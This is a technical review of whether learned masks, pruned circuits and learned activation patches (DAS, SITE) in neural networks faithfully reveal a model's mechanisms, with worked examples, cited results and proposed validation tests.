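In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) found that pruned networks usually retrain better if the removed weights stay at zero than if they stay at their random starting values, apparently because most of those weights were moving towards zero anyway. If zeroing weights has some of the same effect as training, a mask alone might improve an untrained network. To test this, they froze a network at its random initial weights and trained only the probability of keeping each weight. The network reached 95.3% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits where guessing gets 10%, and 65.4% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They raised these figures further by giving all the weights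 in a layer the same size but keeping their random signs, and by scaling up the surviving weights to make up for the missing ones.

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, extended this to ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs. Each weight has a trainable score, the network uses the top 30% in each layer, and a straight-through estimator updates the scores. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, did the same for translation, with one random layer that they applied repeatedly under a different mask each time. The best results without any weight training were:

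| Network and task | Random weights, learned mask | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, MNIST | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| Six-layer convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 76.5% | 78.3% |
| Wide ResNet-50, ImageNet | 73.3% | 78.1% |
| Small transformer, German to English | 29.5 BLEU | 34.7 BLEU |
| Larger transformer, English to German | 17.3 BLEU | 27.5 BLEU |

Ramanujan and colleagues explain this by counting. Let $q$ be the tiny probability that a given subnetwork happens to do the task well, and $S$ the number of subnetworks. If we treat the subnetworks as independent, the probability that none of them works is

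$$(1-q)^S \approx e^{-qS}.$$

A network with only 10,000 weights has $2^{10{,}000}$ subnetworks, or about $10^{3010}$. Even if the chance that any given subnetwork works is only $q = 10^{-1000}$, about $10^{2010}$ of them would work.

Their experiments fit this account. Accuracy was highest when the mask kept 30% to 70% of the weights, roughly where the number of possible subsets is largest. Widening the network also helped, even when the number of kept weights stayed the same, so the benefit came from having more subnetworks to choose from. High accuracy after masking therefore doesn't prove that the original weights contained the ability.

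### Repeating the search on an untrained model

The obvious control is to run the same mask training on a model with random weights and see how much of the result survives. Cao and colleagues did this for their masks over BERT. They trained a mask over neurons, along with a small classifier, in three versions of the model: the pretrained one, one with random weights everywhere except in the word embeddings, and one with random weights throughout. The scores, out of 100, were:

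| Task | Pretrained | Only embeddings kept | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Grammatical structure of a sentence | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Names of people, places and organisations | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |

For parts of speech, most of the score is available without the pretrained layers, because the word alone is usually enough to determine the answer. The score of 93.4 is therefore weak evidence that those layers process grammar. For sentence structure, the pretrained layers add over 32 points that neither the mask nor the classifier could supply. Fine-tuning all the weights of the fully random model reached 74.5 on that task, compared with 39.8 for the mask, so learning a mask over neurons is a much weaker form of training than fine-tuning all the weights.

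The control also shows that the method doesn't by itself produce the ordering of tasks across layers found in the pretrained model. There, the surviving weights for parts of speech lay in lower layers than those for sentence structure, and those for names lay higher still. With the layers reset, the surviving weights were spread evenly.

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (*Break It Down*, 2023) used a random-model control to test the stronger claim that networks split a task into parts and carry out each in its own subnetwork. In one task, a network must pick the odd one out of four images. In the other three images, one shape is inside another and also touches it. After training the network on this combined rule, they froze it and trained a mask over its weights to keep only the ability to detect "inside". If the network handles the two relations separately, the subnetwork should do well on "inside"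 and badly on "touching", and removing it should have the opposite effect. They also ran language versions of the task with BERT-Small, where the masks covered up to 12.8 million weights.

Repeating the search on random networks again produced subnetworks that could make one judgement and not the other, so half of the expected pattern appears without any training. The ablation results, however, differed between trained and random networks. In a random ResNet-50, an image network, removing the subnetwork reduced accuracy to chance on both judgements. In a random BERT-Small, removing it often left the target judgement intact and damaged the other one, the reverse of what would happen in a modular network.

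The ResNet-50 half of this comparison is less informative than it looks, because an untrained image network has no ability for an ablation to remove. The comparison was still useful, since it led Lepori and colleagues to mark some of their results as unsupported. For ResNet-50, three of the six judgements they examined gave patterns not significantly different from those of a random model. The control may also have been too lenient, because they chose the mask-training settings by how well the ablations separated the two judgements in the trained models, then reused those settings on the random ones. Tuning the settings for the random models as well would have been fairer.

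### How much can a mask over heads hold?

All these masks cover neurons or individual weights. Causal head gating and SITE learn one number per head, which leaves far fewer possible masks. Keeping 30% of the 69 million weights in Wide ResNet-50 allows roughly $2^{61{,}000{,}000}$ choices. A binary mask over the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B allows $2^{1024}$, or about $10^{308}$, so it can hold at most 1,024 bits. With $q = 10^{-1000}$ as before, the chance that at least one such mask works is about $10^{-692}$. SITE's coefficients are continuous and could in principle hold more, but rounding them lowers accuracy by only about one point.

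A mask can be too small to store the ability it reveals. Picking one French word out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so a 1,024-bit head mask could specify about 100 translations. If a model with that mask correctly translates 1,000 words that were not in the training data, most of the dictionary must already be in its weights (or, for SITE, in the stored activations, which the 1,024 bits don't include). Cao and colleagues reduced their mask to a single on/off choice for each of BERT's 72 weight matrices, and accuracy on parts of speech and sentence structure remained high, although 72 bits can't contain a grammar of English. The classifier they trained on top could hold more, but a classifier of the same form did poorly on sentence structure with the random models.

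Counting bits doesn't rule out memorisation of a small training set. With four possible labels, the answers to SITE's 50 or so training examples take up about 100 bits, which would easily fit in the mask. The evidence against memorisation is accuracy on new examples.

Limiting a mask's capacity also doesn't rule out the case of the two cancelling heads, where the mask needs only one bit to create a behaviour that the full model lacks, because the trained weights already supply everything else. The limit stops a mask from storing a dictionary, but the mask may still be able to connect a gender detector to the wrong word.

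For SITE, the closest check to a random-weight control is Park and colleagues' injection of random vectors. Nam and colleagues checked their gates by ablation, across seeds and against patching. All of these checks keep the model's trained weights. For head masks, a random-weight control would add little because it would mainly test what the capacity argument already covers. A Llama with random weights would almost certainly fail to translate under any head mask. Keeping the trained weights and fitting the mask to a task that the model doesn't perform would be a more demanding test.

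### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

An experiment of that kind is central to a recent dispute. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which should make its role easier to trace.

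They extracted circuits for 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. The units of the mask, called nodes, are much finer than heads: individual neurons, individual channels within a head, and individual places where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. To prune the model, they trained an on/off switch for each node with a kind of straight-through estimator and penalised each node left on. Switching a node off replaces its activation with its mean over the pretraining data (mean ablation).

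After training, they look for the smallest number of nodes that reaches a task loss of 0.15, which means a typical probability of 86% for the right answer. They then fit a scale and a shift to the logits, because the pruned models are often badly calibrated. They are unsure whether this step is justified in general.

At equal pretraining loss, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in a dense one. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and a second encodes its type. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string.

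Gao and colleagues also tested whether the full model needs the circuit, and found that ablating only the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on the tasks. If the mask had assembled the circuit entirely from nodes the full model didn't need for the tasks, ablating them would not have caused this damage.

Their best evidence concerns a circuit for closing nested lists, which they reduced further by hand. The circuit estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole context. If the unpruned model works this way, a long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The unpruned model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. The circuit therefore predicted an error that nobody had used to find it. But this was one of three circuits they studied closely, and they chose all three because they seemed simple.

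They acknowledge that replacing nodes with averages is not a full test of faithfulness. Causal scrubbing, a stricter method, replaces an irrelevant node with any value it takes on real data, and in early experiments this test was much harder to pass with their circuits. They defend averages partly by arguing that unnatural activations should hurt performance much more often than they help. That is reasonable for an arbitrary ablation, but an optimiser searches for the activations that help, and they ran 256 pruning jobs for each model and task to tune its settings.

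### Do the circuits match the full model?

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained two-layer versions of these models on simple English stories and replicated the main results. On two of three tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model. On the third task, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable. Drori then checked whether the circuits describe what the full model does.

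In the ordinary pronoun task, the model continues "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" and the same kind of sentence about Mia with "she". Drori changed the targets to "is" for men's names and "when" for women's names, a nonsense task that the model has no reason to have learned. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the target word a probability of about 95%. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so size is somewhat informative. But someone who saw only the 30-node circuit and its low loss might well conclude that the model contains a mechanism for the nonsense task.

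The model already represents whether a name is male or female, so the mask only had to route that information to different words. Choosing 30 of 100,000 nodes to do this takes only about 390 bits, well under the 1,024 available to a mask over Llama's heads. Heads are far coarser than nodes, so a head mask may not be able to do the same thing, and the bit count can't determine whether it could.

Drori next examines a second-layer head that, in the full model, attends strongly from the end of the sentence to the name. The pronoun circuit includes this head, but pruning removes all its query and key nodes, so it attends equally to all tokens. The circuit still works because its remaining value nodes are active almost only on names. In the full model, equal attention would mix in signals from many other active value nodes. The circuit therefore omits an important part of the model's computation,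 finding the name.

Pruning can also change a node's function. In a circuit for questions, one node is negative on questions and near zero elsewhere, and the circuit uses it to lower the logit of the question mark. In the full model, the same node's activation at the end of a sentence doesn't predict whether the sentence is a question. Drori found two similar cases in circuits for choosing between "him" and "her". A node's activation depends on earlier nodes, so deleting them can change what it represents. A label based on the node's behaviour in the pruned model may therefore describe something pruning created.

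The last test uses new prompts. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the right continuation is "him", since the pronoun refers to the first name. Drori pruned only on prompts where the two names differ in gender, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun about 81% of the time on such prompts, compared with 89% on the original kind, so it must mostly follow the first name. Of 100 pruning runs with different seeds, 77 reached a good loss, but many of those circuits were almost always wrong on same-gender prompts because they chose the opposite of the second name's gender.

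The full model may contain both rules, with the second one weaker, which would fit the eight-point drop. Pruning would then have located a real but minor mechanism and left out the main one. The seeds are also not fully independent, because Drori tuned the pruning settings once for each model and task and used them for all 100 runs.

One cause may be the final normalisation, which also accounts for part of self-repair. Suppose 20 nodes each add 0.1 in the direction of the right answer, and the final hidden state has size 10. Normalisation divides by that size, so the signal becomes $2/10 = 0.2$. A circuit with only two of these nodes adds 0.2, but if pruning has shrunk the hidden state to size 1, the signal after division is also $0.2/1 = 0.2$. Drori prevented this by using the full model's divisors in the pruned model. The circuits became much larger. On same-gender prompts they did better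 in a larger model and worse in a smaller one, so normalisation is at most part of the problem.

### How far does the criticism reach?

Unlike OpenAI, Drori replaced deleted nodes with zero, having found that this usually gave smaller circuits. Drori later wrote that averages might have been more faithful, though they would have required about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. A commenter on Drori's post reported that averages generally gave smaller circuits. Because Drori's method differed from OpenAI's, the four tests don't show that any particular circuit in the OpenAI paper is wrong.

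They do show that the paper's necessity test can miss serious errors. The value nodes in the pronoun circuit probably carry the name's gender in the full model too, so removing them would damage the model and the circuit would pass the test, even though it leaves out how the model finds the name. The criticism also affects the 16-fold difference in size, since the same pruning method produced both sizes. Drori proposes repeating the comparison with a pruning method that selects for faithfulness, and doesn't conclude that sparse training is a mistake.

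Another commenter objected that even if a usable screw can turn up among enough random scraps of metal, the shape of a real screw is still informative. This is right, so masks on random networks can't by themselves discredit a circuit from a trained model. Drori's tests go further by comparing the circuit with the trained model it came from.

The most practical suggestion in the comments came from a researcher who had seen similar effects when pruning another kind of computational graph. With enough nodes to delete, one can nearly always find some whose removal upsets a balance in just the right way. The proposed remedy is to stop deleting all the unwanted nodes at once. If $C$ is the set of nodes to keep, an adversary chooses which of the others to ablate, $r$, so as to make the loss as high as possible:

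$$\min_{C}\ \max_{r}\ \mathcal{L}(C, r).$$

With the two cancelling heads, the adversary would switch the second one back on, and the apparent ability would disappear. Without limits, the adversary could also break a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise in the deleted nodes. The commenter's group therefore makes it choose one set of ablations for a whole batch of prompts, so that it can't tailor the noise to each prompt.

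## Can a learned injection do more than the model does by itself?

Removing one of two heads that cancel each other can give a model a behaviour it doesn't otherwise show. An injection can have a similar effect if it copies only part of an activation and leaves out the part that would counteract it. Most of the evidence comes from distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns which part of an activation to copy from one run into another.

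### Swapping one direction of an activation

Geiger, Wu and colleagues designed DAS to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm (*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, 2023). The researcher first guesses the algorithm, then looks for its variables inside the network, an order Méloux and colleagues call "what-then-where".

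Looking for a variable in individual neurons can fail even in a tiny network. One of Geiger and colleagues' example networks takes two inputs, $p$ and $q$, each 0 or 1, and answers "true" only if both are 1. It rotates the pair by 20° and checks whether the two resulting numbers add up to more than 1.8. The input (0, 1) gives the hidden state (−0.34, 0.94), and (1, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28). Copying the first hidden number from the (1, 1) run into the (0, 1) run gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer is still "false". It would have changed to "true" if that number stood for $p$. After rotating the hidden state back by 20°, the first coordinate is exactly $p$, and copying that coordinate does change the answer to "true".

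DAS learns such a rotation while the network stays frozen:

1. The network processes a base prompt and a source prompt.
2. The method rotates the activation from each run, copies some coordinates from the source run into the base run, and rotates the result back.
3. The base run continues, and the loss compares its output with what the algorithm would give after the same swap.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the two outputs agree. In a small network that determines whether two pairs of objects are both matching or both mismatched, DAS reached 100% on its training data, while alignments with individual neurons reached at most 73%. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) adds a learned mask that sets how many coordinates to swap.

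With a single coordinate, DAS amounts to learning a direction $d$ of length 1. If $\Delta = h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}$ is the difference between the two activations, the patched activation is

$$h_{\text{base}} + (d\cdot\Delta)\,d.$$

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) accordingly describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis.

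In published results, copying one direction often has a larger effect than copying the whole activation, even though the whole activation includes every direction. On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as copying the whole activation. A sentiment direction that Tigges and colleagues published in 2024 scored 109.8% on a scale where copying the whole activation scores 100%.

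### The dispute over dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a learned direction can activate a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. Their toy network turns an input $x$ into the hidden state $(x, 0, x)$, multiplies the three numbers by 0, 2 and 1, and adds the results. The output is $x$, and it comes entirely from the third hidden number. The first is causally disconnected because it is multiplied by 0. The second is dormant, meaning that it is always 0 but changing it would change the output.

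Suppose we patch from the input 5 into the input 1 along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the network's normal output for the input 5, although the patch did not change the number that carries the signal. The disconnected number determines the size of the patch because it differs between the runs, and the dormant number passes the change on to the output.

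Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the John-and-Mary task. They trained a direction in the layer 8 MLP to encode which name comes first, then patched from prompts with the names in the opposite order. Copying the MLP's whole activation shifted the logit difference 8% the wrong way, towards the original answer. Patching along the learned direction removed 46.7% of the logit difference. The MLP's output matrix maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its activation space are disconnected from its output. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction and patched along the rest, the effect fell to 13.5%. They call this an interpretability illusion.

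Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". They consider such effects to be facts about how networks represent information, and would treat well-supported examples as "evidence of latent causal structure". They also object to the test, because it appears to reject the right answer when applied to the toy network's third hidden number, the one that Makelov and colleagues regard as faithful. Without the disconnected part of that direction, patching from 5 into 1 gives an output of only 1.8.

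Patching along a direction requires rescaling the remaining vector to length 1, which that calculation doesn't do. With rescaling, the output is 5 and the faithful direction passes. The illusory direction also passes, because the toy network reads its hidden state along only one direction, and the part along that direction is all that remains of either candidate. The test therefore can't distinguish the two candidates here, although it can be informative for an MLP with 768 readable dimensions. Makelov and colleagues say that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, because rotating the hidden layer would exchange the directions' roles. In a real model, such a rotation would have to mix activations from separate components.

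The two groups also disagree about the size of the effect. The MLP direction made the model prefer the other name in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that when the model is nearly undecided, a tiny change in probability can halve the logit difference without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a signal, and that three with an effect of this size would together reverse the answer. Their argument is a good reason to measure logits, but it doesn't show whether the MLP contributes anything in an ordinary run.

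### Can the learned map do part of the task?

A more flexible map than a rotation can produce even stronger results. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted map can align any algorithm with any network that solves the task. In their experiments on the John-and-Mary task, nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange accuracy even in language models with random weights, which don't solve the task. In one experiment that used different names for training and testing, accuracy on the test names was low, so the map had partly memorised the training names.

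Rotations are far more limited, but Sutter and colleagues found that they too sometimes gave higher accuracy than the network itself, and suggest that a rotation may also "learn the task". Geiger and colleagues had seen signs of this in a control with random networks, where DAS did no better than chance when the hidden layer was small but became more accurate once the layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input. As with masks on random networks, a larger search space contains more solutions that don't come from training.

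### Why a part can exceed the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove when a part exceeds the whole, and their proof requires no nonlinear map. Let $w$ be the gradient of the output measure with respect to the activation. To first order, which means treating the output's response as a straight line, copying the direction $d$ changes the output by

$$e(d) = (w\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta).$$

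The first factor is how strongly the output responds to a change along $d$, and the second is how much the two runs differ along $d$. For a complete set of perpendicular directions $d_1, \dots, d_n$, the effects add up to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w\cdot d_i)(d_i\cdot\Delta) = w\cdot\Delta,$$

because the dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their coordinates in any perpendicular basis. The right-hand side is the first-order effect of copying the whole activation, the quantity that attribution patching estimates. One direction therefore exceeds the whole exactly when the effects of the remaining directions add up to less than zero.

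Two dimensions are enough to show this. Let $\Delta = (1,0)$, so that the runs differ only in the first coordinate:

| | $w=(1,1)$ | $w=(0,1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 1 | 0 |
| Best direction | 1.207 | 0.5 |
| Direction perpendicular to it | −0.207 | −0.5 |

The best direction always lies halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$. For $w=(1,1)$ it is about (0.924, 0.383), and its effect is 1.307 × 0.924 = 1.207. Copying it changes the activation by (0.854, 0.354), so the second coordinate moves even though it is the same in both runs. Copying the perpendicular direction as well would move the second coordinate back and return the effect to 1.

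For $w=(0,1)$, the output depends only on the second coordinate, which is the same in both runs. Copying the whole activation therefore has no effect, but copying only its component along the direction halfway between the two axes has an effect of 0.5. This direction combines what Makelov and colleagues call a disconnected part (the first coordinate) and a dormant part (the second).

In both cases, the direction that isolates the difference between the runs is $\Delta$ itself, and its effect equals that of the whole activation. A larger effect is therefore no sign that a direction isolates the variable more cleanly. If $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $\Delta$, and is less than 90°, the best direction exceeds the whole by the factor

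$$\frac12\left(1+\frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right),$$

which is 1.207 at 45° and about 3.4 at 80°.

The usual DAS loss favours this excess. It is the cross-entropy $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the source prompt's answer. Suppose the model gives that answer a probability of 90% on the source prompt. Reproducing that run exactly gives a loss of 0.105, while a direction that raises the probability to 99% gives 0.010. Training therefore favours a patch that makes the model more confident than the source prompt does. If the loss is instead the squared difference from the effect of the whole activation, exceeding that effect increases the loss.

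### Changing only the objective

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They began with the last layer's output at the last token. The comparison is exact there because only the final normalisation and the output matrix follow, so copying the whole activation has the same effect as replacing the entire prompt.

DAS trained with cross-entropy exceeded the effect of the whole in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. Where some direction could exceed it, the typical result was 1.6 to 3.0 times that effect, depending on the model. Training from the same starting directions with a squared-error loss, with the effect of the whole as the target, gave results a median of 3% away from the target. On tasks with two possible answers, the median angle between $w$ and $\Delta$ was about 80°. Before any training, this angle predicted the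 largest possible effect, typically to within 2% to 6%.

The exceptions also fit this explanation. In 28 combinations, some direction could exceed the whole, but the direction trained with cross-entropy didn't. In 27 of these, the base prompt's answer, usually "ever", was already very improbable. Lowering its probability further barely reduces cross-entropy, so training favours the direction with the largest effect less strongly. Overfitting to particular words doesn't fully explain the excess, because the excess persisted in 223 of 224 cases on one benchmark's unseen test prompts. But it often disappeared when the test sentences had a different construction.

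A whole activation at one position inside the network doesn't carry everything that distinguishes the prompts, so Tanyel and Ayvaz measured its effect separately at each place. One task asks a small Qwen model to judge a film from the text "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it." Copying the whole layer 10 activation at the verb produced 9% of the effect of replacing the prompt, while the DAS direction produced 86%. Fixing all later attention weights at their base-run values reduced the direction's effect to 9% as well, so the direction had worked mainly by making later positions attend more to the verb.

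Across six small models, DAS had a larger effect than copying the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output even though copying the whole activation had no significant effect, but most of these changes were small. Using a squared error loss to train DAS to match the whole activation's effect at each place again removed most of the excess, but using the same loss to match the effect of replacing the entire prompt did not.

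These results show that the size of a learned effect depends heavily on what the loss rewards. They don't prove that the whole activation is the right standard, because training toward a target tends to reach it if some direction allows it. Copying a whole activation can also understate a contribution, because several positions may have to change together. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore also measured how much effect a place adds when it is patched together with one other part of the sentence. This measurement can still miss contributions that require three or more parts.

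### What happens to published results?

Tanyel and Ayvaz found that CausalGym's released code swaps the token positions of the base and source prompts, which matters for 19 of the 29 tasks. On the other ten, DAS scored higher than the whole activation in all 90 published results, while the other methods did so in 76 of 600. DAS is the only method in CausalGym's ranking whose objective rewards a larger effect, so its lead is not evidence that it locates variables better. The benchmark's account of how one grammatical signal moves through a model held up when Tanyel and Ayvaz compared it with whole activations.

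The sentiment direction averaged 114.7% across three random seeds, but the 95% interval ran from 85% to 137%, so the result isn't reliably above 100%.

Benchmarks that count correct answers can hide the excess. If the whole activation and the learned direction both give the right answer every time, their accuracies are equal even if one changes the logits three times as much. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore propose three steps for reporting a learned effect:

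1. Measure the effect of copying the whole activation at the same place, alone and together with one other part of the sentence, and take the larger contribution as the reference.
2. Report the learned effect divided by this reference. If the ratio is reliably above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective selected, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the place.
3. If the whole activation has no positive effect but the learned direction does, don't conclude that the network uses that place.

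They also recommend repeating the patch with attention fixed, to see how the effect reaches the output. All this requires at most five patched runs per prompt pair at each place, and no gradients.

### What carries over to whole heads?

The activations of the heads in one layer are separate segments of one long vector, so they are perpendicular and the same sum applies. Suppose overwriting three heads with their task embeddings would change the correct answer's logit by 2, 1 and −1.5. To first order, overwriting all three adds 1.5, but overwriting only the first two adds 3. SITE, which learns how far to overwrite each head, can learn to select only those two because its loss also falls as the probability of the correct answer rises. But it is more constrained than DAS because it can't choose a direction within a head.

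Wu and colleagues found that DAS directions confined to single heads in one layer of GPT-2 small had an interchange accuracy of 0%, and that accuracy rose as they let the direction cover more heads. They conclude that the information about name order is distributed across the heads. This may be right, but each added head also gives the optimiser more dimensions in which to find a direction that does more than the model does by itself. Copying the full output of the same groups of heads would show how much of the rise comes from the heads themselves.

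The natural standard for SITE is the prompt with worked examples. Since only heads carry information between positions in a model like Llama, copying every head's last-token activation from a ten-example prompt with the same query would produce the same first answer token as that prompt, so a complete transfer would be about as accurate. SITE reached 90.0% on the 57 short tasks, compared with 76.8% for the ten-example prompt. Yang and colleagues' trained task vectors also beat the eight-example prompts they were meant to match.

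This suggests that part of these methods' effect doesn't come from what the model did with the examples. That conclusion is an inference from accuracies, and the experiments on DAS don't establish it. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested swaps between two runs and caution that their numbers don't carry over to steering. The gains also have several other possible explanations.

Averaging activations over 50 prompts seems to explain little of the gain, though it could reduce noise by removing the quirks of any particular set of examples. When Park and colleagues took the activations from a single prompt instead, accuracy was still 89.7% on the short tasks and fell slightly, from 58.0% to 56.8%, on the reasoning tasks of Big-Bench Hard. However, the coefficients could also have adapted to the quirks of that one prompt.

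Training on more labelled data could account for much of SITE's gain over the ten-example prompt, because SITE trains on correct answers over hundreds of updates. LoRA, which also trains on labels but doesn't imitate a prompt, beat the ten-example prompt too. Longer prompts give mixed evidence. With 100 examples, ordinary prompting caught up with SITE on classifying news and finding the names of organisations, but the extra examples helped little on picking the middle or the alphabetically last of five words. A shortage of examples in the prompt therefore doesn't fully explain the gain on those last two tasks.

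Part of the gain may come from the model giving more answers in the expected format, which also raised SITE's score on ANLI.

SITE still beat the ten-example prompt by about six points when random vectors replaced the task embeddings, so training the coefficients can produce a gain of that size without any transfer.

For trained task vectors, labels are an especially plausible explanation, because the vector never has to resemble an activation from a prompt with examples. Yang and colleagues found that adding a trained vector to a prompt that already had eight examples improved accuracy further, but adding an extracted vector didn't. On classifying film reviews, a trained vector reached 92.9%, compared with 91.6% for a LoRA of similar size. One would expect these results from a small form of fine-tuning.

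Changing the objective could also help separate the explanations for SITE. One could train its coefficients to match the model's own predictions on ten-example prompts, right or wrong, instead of the correct answers. If accuracy then fell to about the ten-example level, with errors on the same queries, the selected heads would be better evidence of how the model uses examples. Heads that SITE selects only when trained on the correct answers might explain the accuracy above that level.

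## What tests should an attribution pass before it is trusted?

Gradient descent chooses the selection for its effect on the loss, so a good score on that same effect is weak evidence for the attribution. Part of the score may be luck. If 1,000 masks were equally good and noise moved their measured scores by about one point, the best of them would typically score 3.2 points too high. Testing on new data removes this advantage, but it doesn't remove a real effect that training created. A mask that switches off one of two cancelling heads, or an injection that does more than the model's own response to examples, also works on prompts outside the training set.

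More convincing tests measure something the loss did not reward. In the introspection study, Zou and colleagues chose one set of 32 heads because copying their outputs from an injected run into a clean run made the model name a word. In injected runs, they later subtracted the change that the injection caused in these heads' outputs. On concepts that the models usually locate, the share of runs with the right word fell from 48.3% to 1.4% in Qwen and from 83.7% to 2.6% in Gemma. In Llama it fell only from 69.3% to 49.8%, so the evidence that reports depend on these heads is much weaker for that model.

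### Tests on a finished selection

The cheapest tests run the model with the selection as it stands and need no more training.

**Held-out data and new formats.** Testing on new prompts shows whether a selection fits only its training examples. If the claim is about how a model picks the right name in a sentence, the test sentences should contain new names, as in the private test set of Mueller and colleagues' benchmark.

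Changing the prompt format shows whether the selection of heads depends on the layout. Park and colleagues ran SITE with five prompt templates, and its average accuracy on the 57 short tasks stayed between 89.0% and 91.2%. SITE therefore works with each template. To show that the same heads matter in each, Park and colleagues would have to select heads with one template and use them unchanged with another, and they don't report that test.

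Zou and colleagues kept their heads unchanged when they replaced the ordered digits with other labels. When the gate heads and the router heads, which affect the choice of word, took their outputs from injections at different words, Gemma named the router heads' word in 62.8% of runs with ordered digits and 14.9% with shuffled number words. But Gemma also did worse with shuffled number words after an ordinary injection, naming the right word in 39.0% of runs, compared with 84.2% with ordered digits. As a share of the success rate after an ordinary injection, the router heads' effect fell from 75% to 38%. That ratio is the figure to report, because it separates poor transfer of the heads from the model's weaker performance with a format.

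The selected heads should be compared with their complement, which is all the heads outside the selection, and with random sets of heads. If the same operation works about as well on the complement, the selection is only one of several adequate sets. If it works badly, the result is harder to interpret, because training pushes heads that are harmful to replace into the complement. Random sets don't have this bias, but they should match the selection in size and in the number of heads per layer, so that depth alone can't explain a difference in results.

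Ten random sets are too few, because a selection that is no better than random still has a 9% chance of beating all ten. With $N$ random sets the chance is $1/(N+1)$, so it falls to 5% with 19 sets and 1% with 99. Zou and colleagues drew ten sets for each mask size and reported a confidence interval for their average. This interval can show that the selection beats a typical random set, but not that it beats nearly all of them.

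Random sets of heads are also a weak baseline because they are not optimised. A fairer comparison is to run the optimiser again with the first selection's heads excluded. If the second selection does equally well, the original heads are sufficient but not unique.

Heads that restore a behaviour when patched in may not be necessary for it, so the next step is to do the opposite and remove them from a run in which the behaviour occurs. The heads should also be removed while the model does unrelated tasks. If accuracy falls on all of these tasks, the heads probably do something general, such as reading the question.

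The **whole-state reference** is the effect of copying the entire state at the same place, and measuring it takes one more run per prompt pair. As Tanyel and Ayvaz showed for learned directions, an effect larger than this reference is not stronger evidence about the model.

### Hypothesis tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues turned several of these comparisons into statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024). An ideal circuit, in their account, preserves the model's behaviour, contains everything the behaviour needs and has no superfluous parts. They test each property separately:

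- **Equivalence.** On each prompt, they compare the circuit's score with the full model's. If the two are equivalent, each should beat the other about half the time.
- **Independence.** They remove the circuit and check whether the scores of what remains still vary with the full model's scores from prompt to prompt. If they do, some of the relevant computation lies outside the circuit.
- **Minimality.** They add random paths to the circuit. Removing one of the circuit's own edges should matter more than removing an edge from an added path.

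In the equivalence and independence tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal, so a circuit can pass because there is too little data to reject that hypothesis. Suppose a circuit beats the model on 65% of prompts. If we ignore the small tolerance the test allows, 13 wins out of 20 give a p-value of 0.26 and the circuit passes, while 65 wins out of 100 give a p-value of 0.004 and it fails. A pass therefore means little unless it is reported with the number of prompts and the smallest difference the test could have detected.

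The equivalence test also ignores the size of the differences. A circuit whose logit difference is far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the other half would pass. Researchers should report the average absolute gap on individual prompts alongside the test result.

Since few circuits in trained models are ideal, Shi and colleagues also offer two looser tests. They call a circuit sufficient if it reproduces the model better than random circuits do, and partially necessary if removing it does more damage than removing random circuits. Most small random circuits don't work at all, so beating them is easy. It is more informative to measure how large random circuits must be to do as well as the candidate.

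The tests covered six circuits from earlier research. Those hard-coded into synthetic models came close to the ideal, while those discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees.

All of these tests assume that the test prompts played no part in choosing the circuit. For a learned mask, this means the researcher did not use them to train the mask or set the penalty.

### What replaces a removed component?

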